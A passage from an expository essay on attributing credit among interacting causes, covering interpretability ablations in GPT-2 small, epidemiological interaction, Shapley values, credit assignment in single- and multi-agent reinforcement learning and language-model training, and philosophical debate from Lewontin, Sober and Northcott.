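Here $\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four runs, and the last factor is the strongest curvature anywhere in that parallelogram. If the stream is a single number and $\Psi(z) = z^2$, with $z' = 0$, $\delta_M = 2$ and $\delta_B = 3$, the interaction is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. This equals the second derivative times the two changes, 2 × 2 × 3. Halving both changes reduces the interaction to a quarter of that, or 3.

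The bound explains why noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically when the two prompts differed in a single word. It also means a researcher can make the interaction small by choosing similar prompts, so a small interaction doesn't show that the head works independently. Large changes don't guarantee a large interaction, even when the function is curved. The interaction is zero if the head and its bypass affect separate terms of a sum, as when $\Psi = z_1^2 + z_2^2$, the head changes only $z_1$, and the bypass changes only $z_2$.

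Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction instead of trying to remove it. Researchers who have run both noising and denoising already have its value. In GPT-2 small, the interaction's sign and size roughly matched what was already known about the heads' roles. But the single number for each head combines its interactions with everything in the bypass, so we can't tell from it which other parts are involved.

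### Removing several parts at once

The same paper has a theorem for removing a whole set of parts $C$. Let $Y(R)$ be the output when the parts in $R$ have their activations from the corrupted prompt, so that $Y(\emptyset)$ is the intact output. Then

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T).$$

NIE is a part's own noising result, and xINT is a *cross-interaction* within the set. For two parts,

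$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(A, B) - Y(\emptyset).$$

The cross-interaction has the opposite sign from the interaction that the bookkeeper reports. Removing the oven leaves takings of 10, removing the baker leaves 20 and removing both leaves 0. The cross-interaction is therefore 10 + 20 − 0 − 100 = −70, and the theorem gives

$$100 = 90 + 80 - 70.$$

The minus sign is needed because the two removal effects count the 70 twice. For the two ovens, which are substitutes, the cross-interaction is +100 and the theorem gives 100 = 0 + 0 + 100. A negative cross-interaction therefore indicates complementarity, not redundancy.

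With three causes, the interaction's sign changes for pairs but not for all three together. For the bakery with a van, the removal effects of 120, 125 and 60 add up to 305. The pairs subtract 100, 30 and 45, and the group of three adds back 30, which leaves 160. The oven and baker pair subtracts 100 instead of 70 because the theorem starts from the full bakery, where the van makes their interaction larger.

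MacLeod and colleagues recommend a version of this calculation that takes little compute. They suggest ablating a group of heads together, then each one separately, and comparing the joint loss with the sum of the separate losses. A difference means that the heads interact, although the test doesn't show which ones. If there is no difference, the heads either don't interact or have interactions that cancel.

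Even an exact cross-interaction isn't enough to tell a complement from an induced cause. Suppose head A only passes a name to head B, which writes it to the output. Ablating A, B or both loses the full 100, so the cross-interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100. Two heads that work side by side as a pure AND would also give −100.

### The case from epidemiology

Epidemiologists have studied interactions for decades, often because they have to decide whom to treat. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in people without a certain gene variant and from 4% to 10% in people with it. A hospital with 100 doses can cure three more people by treating the first group or six more by treating the second. The interaction is the difference between the drug's effects in the two groups, 3 percentage points, and it measures how much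 the choice matters. An average effect for the drug would hide this difference, and so would a ratio, since the drug multiplies the cure rate by 2.5 in both groups.

The same reasoning applies to smoking and asbestos. In the figures VanderWeele and Knol use, asbestos adds about 6 lung cancers per 1,000 non-smokers but about 36 per 1,000 smokers. They conclude that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

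They also report interactions as shares of a joint effect, as the bookkeeper does. In a study of lung cancer patients in Massachusetts, the joint effect of smoking and a gene variant was 0.8% from the variant alone, 51.4% from smoking alone and 47.8% from their interaction. The interaction's share is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 33% to 62%. Splitting the interaction equally would have credited the variant with about a quarter of the joint effect, although the variant appears to do almost nothing in people who have never smoked. Reporting the interaction separately shows that people with the variant could avoid nearly all of its harm by not smoking.

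Interactions also matter when one cause brings about another. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, note that statisticians often treat this kind of interaction as a nuisance because it makes direct and indirect effects harder to separate. They compare two simplified diseases. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. The inflammation therefore causes cancer only while the reflux continues, and the whole effect is interaction. Heavy radiation permanently damages the reproductive organs, and the damage causes infertility whether or not the radiation continues, so the whole effect is pure mediation. A doctor who knows which pattern applies can tell whether removing the original cause will still help once the damage has begun.

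None of this establishes that two causes physically affect each other. VanderWeele and Knol describe two genetic variants, each of which stops the body from producing a different protein, and a disease that occurs only if both proteins are missing. The table is a pure AND, but the proteins can't be acting on each other, since neither is present when the disease occurs.

### Long lists and how to search them

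The full list for $n$ causes has $2^n - 1$ entries. Even if groups are limited to five words, a text of 100 words contains about 79 million of them. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) reports that a standard way of computing interaction indices, which goes through the groups one by one, doesn't work beyond about 20 features.

Interaction terms for large groups are also hard to interpret. The −200 for the network that needs two of its three parts corrects for three pairs that each count for 100 when the output can't exceed 100. It doesn't mean that the third part does any harm.

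Even a pair's interaction can mislead, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020) show in *How does this interaction affect me?* with the words "bad" and "awful" in a film review. If each word alone lowers a model's rating by 3 and both together lower it by 4, their interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2, so a reader may see a positive number next to two negative words. Tsang and colleagues use interactions only to find groups of words that belong together, and then report each group's joint effect, here −4.

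The method finds the groups by testing each pair in only two situations, with all other features at their actual values and with all others at the baseline. It squares the two interactions before averaging them, so opposite signs can't cancel. This would detect the pairs in the two-of-three network that both indices missed. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features, which is manageable for a paragraph of text. The method assumes that no larger interaction depends on a mixture of actual and baseline features. It also merges overlapping pairs, so it has the same weakness as Shapley Sets: it would put the oven, the baker and the van in one group and report only the total of 160.

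*ProxySPEX* searches for larger interactions without testing every group. It hides random sets of words and records the model's output, then trains a substitute that is faster to run to predict the output from which words are visible. The substitute is a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. ProxySPEX extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest, typically about 200. An earlier method, SPEX, needed about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five features among 100. ProxySPEX matches its accuracy with about a tenth as many runs. Epidemiologists face a similar problem with mixtures of many exposures, and *Semiparametric discovery and estimation of interaction in mixed exposures using stochastic interventions* also searches for the interacting exposures before estimating how strongly they interact.

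ProxySPEX can skip most groups because it assumes that few interactions matter and that when a large group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups of those features also have effects. Butler and colleagues checked the second assumption on 20 examples each of judging sentiment and captioning images. For the strongest interactions, more than 80% of the groups formed by leaving out one feature were also among the strongest. They measured strength against the average over all ways of hiding features, not against a blank baseline. On that measure, even the inputs to a pure AND have individual effects, so the trees can find the interaction one feature at a time. With XOR, showing or hiding either input makes no difference on average, so a tree that picks the most useful feature at each step gains nothing by starting with either one.

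## Giving credit so that agents learn

Someone accounting for a past result can use a list of solo effects and interactions, but a program that learns by trial and error needs one number for each action. The number's sign determines whether the action becomes more likely (positive) or less likely (negative) next time. In reinforcement learning, credit is this training signal. Researchers judge it by whether and how quickly behaviour improves, not by whether it divides a past success correctly.

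A designer may need to assign credit among one agent's actions over time or among several agents that share a reward.

### Credit over time

Suppose an agent can pick up a key in one room and then try a door in the next. The door opens only with the key, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it opens and 0 otherwise. The two actions form a pure AND, so each has a removal effect of 1.

The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, which gives each action a probability. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, often with later rewards counted slightly less. REINFORCE, the simplest learning method of this kind, makes every action in an episode more likely in proportion to the whole return. This also reinforces irrelevant actions, such as a detour on the way to the door. These errors average out over many episodes, because the agent also succeeds without the detour,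 and those episodes make the detour less likely. But the noise in each episode's credit slows learning.

Most methods reduce the noise by comparing an action with what the agent usually achieves from the same situation. This is the *advantage*,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the average return from situation $s$ under the current policy and $Q(s,a)$ is the average return after taking action $a$ there. Subtracting $V(s)$ doesn't change the average update, because it lowers the credit of every available action equally and so favours none of them.

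In the key-and-door task, the advantages in a successful episode depend on the agent's habits:

| Current policy | $V$ at the start | Credit for the key | Credit for the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the key half the time, then tries the door half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Takes the key half the time, then always tries the door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always does both | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, taking the key raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, and trying the door raises it from 0.5 to 1. Once the agent always tries the door, all the credit goes to the key. Once it always does both, neither action gets any credit, although both are still necessary. That would be a strange account of why the agent succeeded, but it works for training because the agent has nothing left to learn.

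The agent has to estimate $V$ from experience. In the simplest form of *temporal-difference learning*, it adjusts its estimate for each situation towards its estimate for the next one. The effect of a reward then spreads back only one step per episode, so a reward after 100 steps takes about 100 episodes to affect the first action. Methods that use estimates from several steps ahead are faster.

### Shapley credit for a sequence of actions

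*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) assigns credit to every step at once. After an episode, the method replays it with some actions resampled from the agent's own policy. The replay reuses the original chance events as long as it stays in the same situations as the original. The contribution of the replaced actions is the original return minus the replay's return, and the Shapley formula divides the total among the individual actions. These credits replace the original rewards.

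In the key-and-door task, an agent that takes each action half the time has an expected return of 0.25 if both actions are resampled. A successful episode returns 1, which leaves 0.75 to divide. The key and the door get 0.375 each, whereas the advantages in the table give 0.25 to the key and 0.5 to the door.

Li and colleagues prove that the new rewards have the same optimal policy as the old ones. The credits add up to the actual return minus the return of a replay in which every action is new. That replay contains no information about which actions the agent originally took, so subtracting its return doesn't change the average update, just as subtracting $V$ doesn't. Li and colleagues state that the average update also stays the same if each action is updated using only its own credit, but the key-and-door task suggests this isn't exact, because the update for the key is correct but the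 update for the door, though in the right direction, is a quarter too small.

They tested the method on two small tasks designed to be hard. In the first task, an agent takes 100 actions, of which at most two matter. The first action chooses between a branch where the last action decides the reward and a branch where a coin flip does. Without added noise, several older methods did as well or better. When they added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to rewards of at most 1, the new method beat all the others, because much of the noise cancels between an episode and its replay. Each episode took twice as many simulated steps, but the method needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

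The second task is a chain of up to 25 correct actions with a reward of 1 at the end, and each step offers a shortcut that ends the episode for about half that reward. Every method started with one successful episode in memory. Only the new method, combined with a scheme for revisiting the most informative parts of past episodes, worked on chains longer than 10 steps, and all the older methods had failed by 15. But it used 16 replays per episode, and it wasn't the best method when Li and colleagues counted all simulated steps. It also got worse on the longest chains. A long chain is a large AND of correct actions, so replacing several at random almost always breaks it, and most replays earn no reward.

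### Credit across agents

For a team, the classic signal is the *difference reward*: the team's reward minus what it would have been without the agent's contribution. In symbols,

$$D_i = R(a_i, a_{-i}) - R(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

where $a_i$ is agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's actions and $c_i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the idea in the late 1990s. Their name for it in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* was "wonderful life utility", because it compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

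The difference reward is a removal effect, so the oven's owner gets a credit of 90 for running the oven and the baker gets 80 for working. These credits add up to 170, more than the takings of 100, but this does no harm because nobody pays them out of the takings. Each agent uses its credit only to compare its own actions. The second term of the formula doesn't depend on what agent $i$ does, so a change in the agent's action changes $D_i$ and the team's reward by the same amount. If the baker stays at home, the takings and the baker's credit both fall by 80, from 100 to 20 and from 80 to 0.

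This guarantee holds only while the other agents' actions stay fixed. With the XOR function from the previous section, each of two idle agents can raise the reward from 0 to 1 by acting alone, but if both act together, the reward stays at 0.

Giving every agent the whole team's reward has the same guarantee but is much noisier. Suppose 100 agents each flip a coin and the team gets 1 for every head. One agent's coin changes the reward by 1, while the other 99 coins typically shift it by about 5 from its average. A difference reward removes the other coins' contribution exactly. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes this advantage as better *learnability*, a kind of signal-to-noise ratio.

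Two practical problems remain. The designer has to choose a default action, and someone has to find out what the team would have earned with it, which usually means running a simulator again for every agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, try to avoid both with a method called COMA. It trains a *critic*, a neural network that predicts the team's return for any combination of actions, and gives each agent the *counterfactual advantage*

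$$A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i)\, Q(s, a'_i, a_{-i}).$$

The sum is the predicted return averaged over agent $i$'s possible actions, weighted by its policy $\pi_i$, with the other agents' actions fixed. If the oven is on and the baker works half the time, the average is (100 + 20)/2 = 60. Working gets +40 and staying at home gets −40, so the two still differ by 80.

COMA clearly outperformed similar methods in combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, where a separate agent controlled each unit. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), COMA was very influential but isn't widely used now, because newer methods tend to do better.

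### Exact and learned credit

A wildfire simulator shows what can go wrong with a learned critic. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, trained teams of eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft with four different signals. The simulator can return to any moment and rerun it with the same random fire spread, so it can compute a difference reward exactly for each step. The burn score measures how long the cells of the map burned, and lower is better:

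| Signal | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 20.9% |
| Local reward for fighting fire nearby | 24.7% |
| Shared team reward | 26.6% |
| Credit from a COMA-style critic | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other signals in all eight pairs of training runs. The local reward did worse partly because it credits both crews when two treat the same cell, while the difference reward gives both zero.

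Moghaddasi then checked four of the critics by replaying each possible action to the end of the fire. The critics predicted the team's return well, with $R^2$ above 0.9, but the credits they assigned were 9 to 42 times too large. They also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. A critic can predict returns accurately and still be useless for assigning credit, because credit is a small difference between two large predictions. If the return is 100 and the agent's choice changes it by only 0.1, an error of 1 is small compared with the return but ten times as large as the change.

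Half of the teams trained with the critic had got stuck on fixed behaviour, but removing the cause didn't help, and the retrained teams scored 27.3%. The problem is in how counterfactual credit was estimated, rather than in the idea itself. This result comes from one simulator and one kind of critic, though Moghaddasi notes that an earlier study also found exact difference rewards better than COMA.

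### When fair shares discourage useful work

Suppose now that working costs the baker 60. With the oven on, working still adds 80 to takings, so the team gains 20 overall. The baker will work for a difference reward of 80, but will stay at home if paid the Shapley value of 45, and takings will then fall to 20. Including the cost in the table of takings doesn't help, because the baker's Shapley value for working then becomes −15.

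This is because the Shapley value includes only half the interaction, while all of it depends on the baker's decision. Fair shares therefore reward effort too little for complements and too much for substitutes. If a second oven costs 30 to run and adds nothing, its owner still gains by running it, because its Shapley value is 50, but the team loses 30. Its difference reward is 0, so with that reward the owner leaves it off.

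An agent's behaviour depends on how much its credit changes with its action, not on how large the credit is. Suppose we subtract a fixed 35 from both agents' difference rewards, whatever they do. When both work, the oven's owner gets 55 and the baker gets 45, which are their Shapley values. A baker who stays at home gets −35, so working is still better by 20. A real baker would quit under this scheme, but a program can't, and its rewards don't have to come out of any takings, so its designer can ignore completeness. An employer who has to pay people out of takings of 100 can't promise them 170. Marginal-product pay has the same problem under increasing returns.

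Completeness still has some support from game theory. A *pure Nash equilibrium* is an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014) proves that a rule that always divides the whole amount guarantees such an equilibrium in every game of a broad class only if it is a weighted form of the Shapley value. Rules based on marginal contributions also guarantee one, but their shares need not add up to the total. *Compensation Design* (2026) shows that Shapley shares may leave no such equilibrium when people have private costs and the employer has a fixed budget.

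A stable outcome isn't necessarily good. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) examines a standard method of bounding how badly independent agents can do. The method can lead designers to think that the agents' rewards should add up to the whole, but some rules that hand out less have better guarantees.

### Where difference rewards give no signal

Difference rewards can also fail. In a pure AND with both agents idle, acting alone adds nothing, so neither agent gets credit for starting. Both stay idle, and the 100 they could earn together never appears in either signal. When two ovens are both running, each difference reward is 0. This is correct in that turning off either oven alone loses nothing, but if running an oven costs anything, both owners have a reason to stop. If both stop in the same update, takings fall to 0. Updating one agent at a time avoids this, because once the first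 oven is off, the second gets a credit of 100.

Exploration can help when agents need each other but are both idle. If each acts at random 10% of the time, the other earns an average of 10 by acting, and both succeed together about once in 100 tries. The odds fall quickly as teams grow. If five agents have to act together, one that acts will find the other four active once in 10,000 tries. Exploration helps even less when acting has a cost. A baker whose effort costs 60 gains from working only if the oven is on more than 60% of the time.

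Agents that explore independently can therefore fail completely. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) tests robots that must coordinate closely to observe a single target. Robots rewarded for the variety of their own experience clustered in the same areas and never completed the task. Those given a counterfactual exploration reward, which takes the rest of the team into account, learned to do it.

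Moghaddasi describes another remedy, D++, which calculates how the team's reward would change if there were extra copies of an agent. If a job needs two identical robots, a lone robot and its hypothetical copy would earn the full 100. D++ wouldn't help the bakery, because a second baker can't replace the oven.

A joint value function can learn from one lucky success that oven and baker together are worth 100. But COMA's comparison keeps the other agent's action fixed, so it still gives the baker no credit while the oven is off. The joint value helps if the agents choose their actions together, or if one acts first and the other responds. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested the second arrangement in a game where two agents earn 1 if their choices are both odd or both even and lose 1 otherwise. A model with one term per agent explained only 18% of the variation in reward.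 Adding a term for every pair of choices raised this to 64% and reduced regret, the average shortfall from the best possible reward during training, from 0.144 to 0.084. The plain shared reward, with no individual credit, gave a regret of 0.104, which was better than individual credit that ignored the interaction.

*Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes replacing COMA's single comparison with a Shapley-based critic, which averages an agent's contribution over all groups of teammates. Such critics give each of the two running ovens a credit of 50 instead of 0. They don't help when a complement is idle. In a pure AND, a baker who works without an oven adds nothing to any group and so gets no credit. Shapley-based critics can also fail to distinguish between roles. In *SHAQ* (2021), a Shapley version of a standard learning method, all agents get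 equal credit once they act optimally.

SHAQ's idealised form provably converges under certain conditions. In practice, however, existing Shapley-based methods are notoriously unstable because they have to learn the values of many groups, according to *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The case for using these methods as training signals is weaker than the case for using exact difference rewards.

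### Training language models

Developers often train language models on problems with a checkable answer, so a solution of thousands of tokens gets a single reward of 1 or 0. The popular method GRPO samples several solutions to the same problem and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight solutions are right, every token in those two gets +0.75 and every token in the others gets −0.25, even the tokens in good steps.

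According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, this works reasonably well for single answers. It is much less informative when a model works as an agent, calling tools over many turns. In one software-engineering set-up, a task took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. In a task that long, a bad tool call in the third turn gets the same credit as dozens of good actions after it.

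Several of the alternatives Zhang describes correspond to positions from earlier sections:

- *VinePPO* estimates an advantage by restarting from points within a solution and counting how often the model still reaches the right answer. It improved on standard training with a learned critic on two sets of mathematics problems.
- *SPRO* uses a removal effect: how much the chance of a correct answer falls when it hides one step. Its developers report training 3.4 times as efficient as with GRPO.
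- *SCAR* treats segments of a solution as players and estimates their Shapley values by sampling.
- *PURE* values a partial solution by its worst remaining step instead of by the sum of the steps' scores.

PURE suits proofs because a proof is close to an AND, in that one false step ruins it. Suppose one solution has five steps that score 0.9 and one that scores 0.1, while another has three steps that each score 0.9. The first solution has the higher sum, 4.6 to 2.7, but PURE uses the minimum, which ranks the second higher, 0.9 to 0.1.

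Other methods use the task's structure to assign credit. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks each required object separately, so moving the first one again earns no more credit. In one example, an agent trained this way put two pillows on a sofa in 13 actions. An agent trained with another method, GiGPO, placed the first pillow and then kept trying to take it from the wrong table until it had used all 50 of its actions. However, agents trained with the new method also sometimes moved objects they had already placed.

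Exact counterfactuals are unusually easy to run on teams of language models. If the agents communicate only through recorded text, a researcher can go back to any message, replace it and let the rest of the team continue. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call their version C3 in *The Trace Is the State*. With four reruns per message, its ranking of alternative messages had a correlation of 0.69 with a more precise ranking based on 16 reruns, compared with 0.73 between two 16-rerun rankings. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29, which fits Moghaddasi's finding about wildfires.

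The method requires the text to be a complete record. Zhang gives an example in which a hidden coin flip determines the agent's action and the reward is always 1. We can't tell from the records whether the other action would have been better or worse in the same hidden state, so even the sign of the credit is unknown.

Some researchers remove an agent's contribution instead of replacing its message, as in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026). Chen and colleagues object that this measures the value of the agent's presence rather than the value of the particular message it wrote. The error is the same for every message the agent might have written at that point, so it doesn't change how those messages rank, but it distorts comparisons between agents.

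Training with C3 raised a two-agent team's score on a set of mathematics problems to 82.8%, compared with 74.5% with a shared reward and 69.3% with a learned critic. The advantage was smaller when the models could write longer answers. C3 also has less to measure in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns in half and used each half to rank the first agent's messages. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in a two-agent chain but only 0.01 in a ten-agent chain, where the first message made little difference to the result.

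*COSAC* avoids the reruns by fitting a statistical model of the reward to episodes the team has already completed, then sampling how later agents would respond to a different action. Each agent gets credit for its direct effect and for the changes it brings about in later agents' behaviour, so the method accounts for induced causes. Deshmukh and colleagues compared methods on simulated teams, giving each method the same number of reward evaluations. With two agents, the shared reward had the lowest regret, 0.116, compared with 0.125 for COSAC. With ten agents, COSAC had the lowest regret, 0.102, compared with 0.125 for the shared reward and 0.273 for C3, which used much of its budget on reruns.

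COSAC also reduced regret by 61% compared with a shared reward when four language models wrote programs together. However, one of the ten programming tasks accounted for 81% of the gain, and without it the reduction was 24%. Both methods ended with the same final reward in 22 of 30 paired runs, so better credit mostly helped the teams learn faster rather than reach a higher final reward.

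## The argument that shares of credit have no meaning

A training signal only has to make an agent better, but someone who asks how much of the bakery's 100 the oven produced wants a fact about the past. Some scientists and philosophers deny that such a fact exists when causes interact. They think the question is a mistake, so an answer of 55 is no better than 20 or 90. Abramovitz took a milder form of this view when he complained that growth accounts treat connected causes as independent.

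The best-known version of this argument comes from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man's job is mixing mortar and the other's is bricklaying, measuring their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. Lewontin finds it even more absurd to say what proportion of a plant's height comes from fertiliser and what proportion from water, or how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. When causes interact, he writes, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values to the causes of that individual event".

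The argument was also political. In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from the high *heritability* of IQ scores that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans must reflect genetic differences. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, across a population, that goes with genetic differences. Lewontin mainly disputed the belief that heritability measures how far a change of environment could alter the trait. A trait with a heritability of 1 can still change completely after a simple change in the environment, which is why doctors can treat some inherited disorders of metabolism.

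### Variation in a field

Scientists who accept that they can't divide one plant's height often divide the differences between plants instead. The usual tool is the *analysis of variance*. For a plant of height $Y$ in a population with average height $m$, it splits the plant's deviation from the average into

$$Y - m = (W - m) + (F - m) + R.$$

Here $W$ is the average height of all plants that got the same water, $F$ is the average height of all plants that got the same fertiliser, and $R$ is the rest, which includes the interaction. Squaring each part and averaging over the population gives the variance due to water, to fertiliser and to the rest.

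Suppose the same kind of plant grows in two fields of 100 plots each:

| Plot | Height of plants | Plots in north field | Plots in south field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, unfertilised | 10 cm | 1 | 1 |
| Dry, fertilised | 20 cm | 1 | 49 |
| Watered, unfertilised | 20 cm | 49 | 1 |
| Watered, fertilised | 60 cm | 49 | 49 |
| *Variance due to water* | | 3% | 96% |
| *Variance due to fertiliser* | | 96% | 3% |

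The heights are the same in both fields, so the biology is too. Water's share is tiny in the north because nearly every plot there has water, and large in the south because half the plots don't. A plant that got both water and fertiliser and grew to 60 cm is 20.5 cm above the average, which is 39.5 cm in each field. In the north, the analysis assigns 0.5 cm of this difference to water and 19.7 cm to fertiliser. In the south, it assigns 19.7 cm to water and 0.5 cm to fertiliser. Yet without water, the plant would have been 40 cm shorter in either field.

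Lewontin therefore calls the analysis of variance "local", meaning that its results depend on which causes happen to vary in a population at a particular time. He makes an exception for additive causes, because each makes the same difference whatever the level of the other. But the exception holds only for effects measured in centimetres. If water and fertiliser each added 10 cm regardless of the other, water's share of the variance would still go from 7% in the north to 93% in the south. Variance shares can therefore change between populations even when the causes don't interact, and this problem would affect even the two bricklayers.

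Another problem is that when causes interact, water's share of the variance need not equal the amount that would disappear if every plot got the same water, though people often assume it does. Suppose a third field has 25 plots of each kind. Its variance is 369 square centimetres, and water accounts for 42% of it. Fertiliser makes a difference of 40 cm to watered plants but only 10 cm to dry ones, so the variance rises to 400 if the farmer waters every plot and falls to 25 if the farmer waters none. Lewontin uses similar cases to argue that nobody can predict such a change from the variance shares alone.

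Analysis of variance can also hide how a cause works. Lewontin describes a chain that runs from body chemistry to skin colour, then to discrimination in hiring, and then to low income. The analysis would show only that economic success is heritable, because it would count the effect of discrimination as genetic.

Ronald Fisher, a founder of the method, had similarly warned scientists in 1918 to avoid "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'" that obscure the distinction between the individual and the population (quoted in Bourrat, 2022).

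Lewontin would replace variance shares with the *norm of reaction*, a record of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment. The heights in the table are a similar record for water and fertiliser. Such records are hard to get for genes, since nobody can raise the same person in several environments. Lewontin found few even for plants and animals. In an experiment with fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, the survival curves of different genotypes crossed, so no single ranking of the genotypes held at all three temperatures.

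Heritability still has defenders. *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective* argues that, in the standard model, heritability measures how much a population's variation would change if genetic differences disappeared. It also finds that the analysis of variance estimates heritability incorrectly when genes and environment interact or vary together. Egeland defends the weaker claim that a heritability above zero makes it more likely that genetic differences cause some of the variation. Both claims concern variation in a population, so Lewontin could accept them and still refuse to divide a single plant's height between genes and environment.

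### Jane and the particle

In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010, first published in 1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober explains why some single events do allow a division of credit. He asks whether gravity or electricity contributes more to a particle's acceleration. Physicists can calculate the gravitational force from the masses and the electrical force from the charges, using a separate law for each, and then add the two. If gravity alone would give an acceleration of 3 and electricity alone 1 in the same direction, the particle accelerates at 4, and gravity contributes three quarters.

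Now take the height of a woman called Jane. No law gives one height that her genes would produce alone and another that her environment would produce alone, so we can't add the two. Without genes or without an environment, there would be no Jane. The question of how much each *contributed* to her height therefore has no answer.

We can still ask what *difference* each made, or how tall Jane would have been with other genes or another upbringing. For the particle, the two questions have the same answer, because gravity contributes 3 and the acceleration would be lower by 3 without it. For Jane, only the question about difference makes sense, and we can't answer it by examining her alone, because we have to learn from other people how tall those with similar genes grow in other environments. We also have to choose the alternative, since Jane's diet may have made almost no difference compared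 with her neighbours' diet and a large difference compared with a famine.

Even in a simple case, a cause can produce an effect without making a difference to whether it happens. Suzy's rock reached the bottle first and broke it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers hadn't. In Sober's version, Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson would have fired if Holmes hadn't.

### Naming the alternative

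Sober concluded that different sciences understand the division of causal responsibility in different ways. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, replies that one formula works for both the particle and the plant. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, writes the strength of a cause $C$ as

$$E(C_1 \,\&\, W) - E(C_0 \,\&\, W),$$

where $E$ is the effect, $C_1$ is the cause as it actually was, $C_0$ is a stated alternative and $W$ is everything else, which stays the same. This is a removal effect whose baseline the user has to name.

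In Northcott's example, a maize plant from an expensive strain grows to 145 cm with the best of three fertilisers. Its genes have a strength of 145 cm if the alternative is no genes at all, and so does its environment if the alternative is one in which nothing grows. Northcott thinks that biologists who call it meaningless to compare genes with environment have these alternatives in mind without saying so. A farmer would compare the plant with those grown from the other strains and fertilisers on sale. The best fertiliser made a difference of 45 cm compared with the average of the other two, while the expensive strain made a difference of 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains. The environment therefore mattered more than the genes for this particular plant, given the farmer's alternatives.

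The same formula handles Holmes. His shot has a strength of 1 compared with nobody firing, and 0 compared with Watson firing instead.

Imagining alternatives isn't enough if we then apply the analysis of variance to them. Northcott shows this with a farmer who can afford either a new greenhouse or a new strain of plant. The yields per plant are:

| | Old greenhouse | New greenhouse |
|---|---|---|
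| Old strain | 4 | 6 |
| New strain | 8 | 2 |

The new strain alone adds 4 and the new greenhouse alone adds 2, so the farmer should buy the strain. But each strain averages 5 across the two greenhouses, so an analysis of variance finds no main effect of genes, and Northcott concludes that a farmer following it would buy the greenhouse. This is a little unfair to the method. A full analysis would assign 20% of the variance to the greenhouse and 80% to the interaction, and the farmer should see from this that averages are unreliable here. It would also show that the new greenhouse has the lower average yield. Even so, the farmer needs to know how each change would affect the present yield, and the variance shares don't show that.

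Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, also challenges the idea that counting is enough to divide credit whenever two contributions come in the same unit. The British and the Prussians both fought Napoleon at Waterloo, and historians can count the soldiers in each army. If neither army could have won alone, each made the whole difference between defeat and victory, even if one had ten times as many men. Lewontin's bricklayers have the same problem if we change the effect to keeping sheep in. Suppose one lays 600 bricks and the other 400, and a wall of fewer than 1,000 won't hold the sheep. Counting still divides the bricks 60 to 40, because bricks are additive, but it doesn't divide the credit for keeping the sheep in.

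Northcott's reply supports comparing the strengths of causes but not assigning them shares of credit. He accepts that strengths can add up to more than the effect, as the bakery's 90 and 80 do, and rejects the idea of "a fixed pie of causal credit". He also grants that no single division is correct. Lewontin could agree with most of this, since a norm of reaction gives the differences that Northcott's formula uses.

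### Ruling out bad divisions

Even if no division of credit is uniquely correct, some may still be wrong. Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, looks for the defensible divisions between two causes that occur in sequence, where the first may influence whether the second occurs. For instance, advertisers want to divide a campaign's sales between a first and a second advertisement.

Weitze proposes four requirements:

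- *Linearity*: the rule satisfies additivity, like the Shapley value, and changing the units from dollars to cents changes only the units of the credit.
- *No credit for no effect*: a cause that could not have affected the outcome gets nothing.
- *No blame for no harm*: a cause that always helps doesn't get negative credit.
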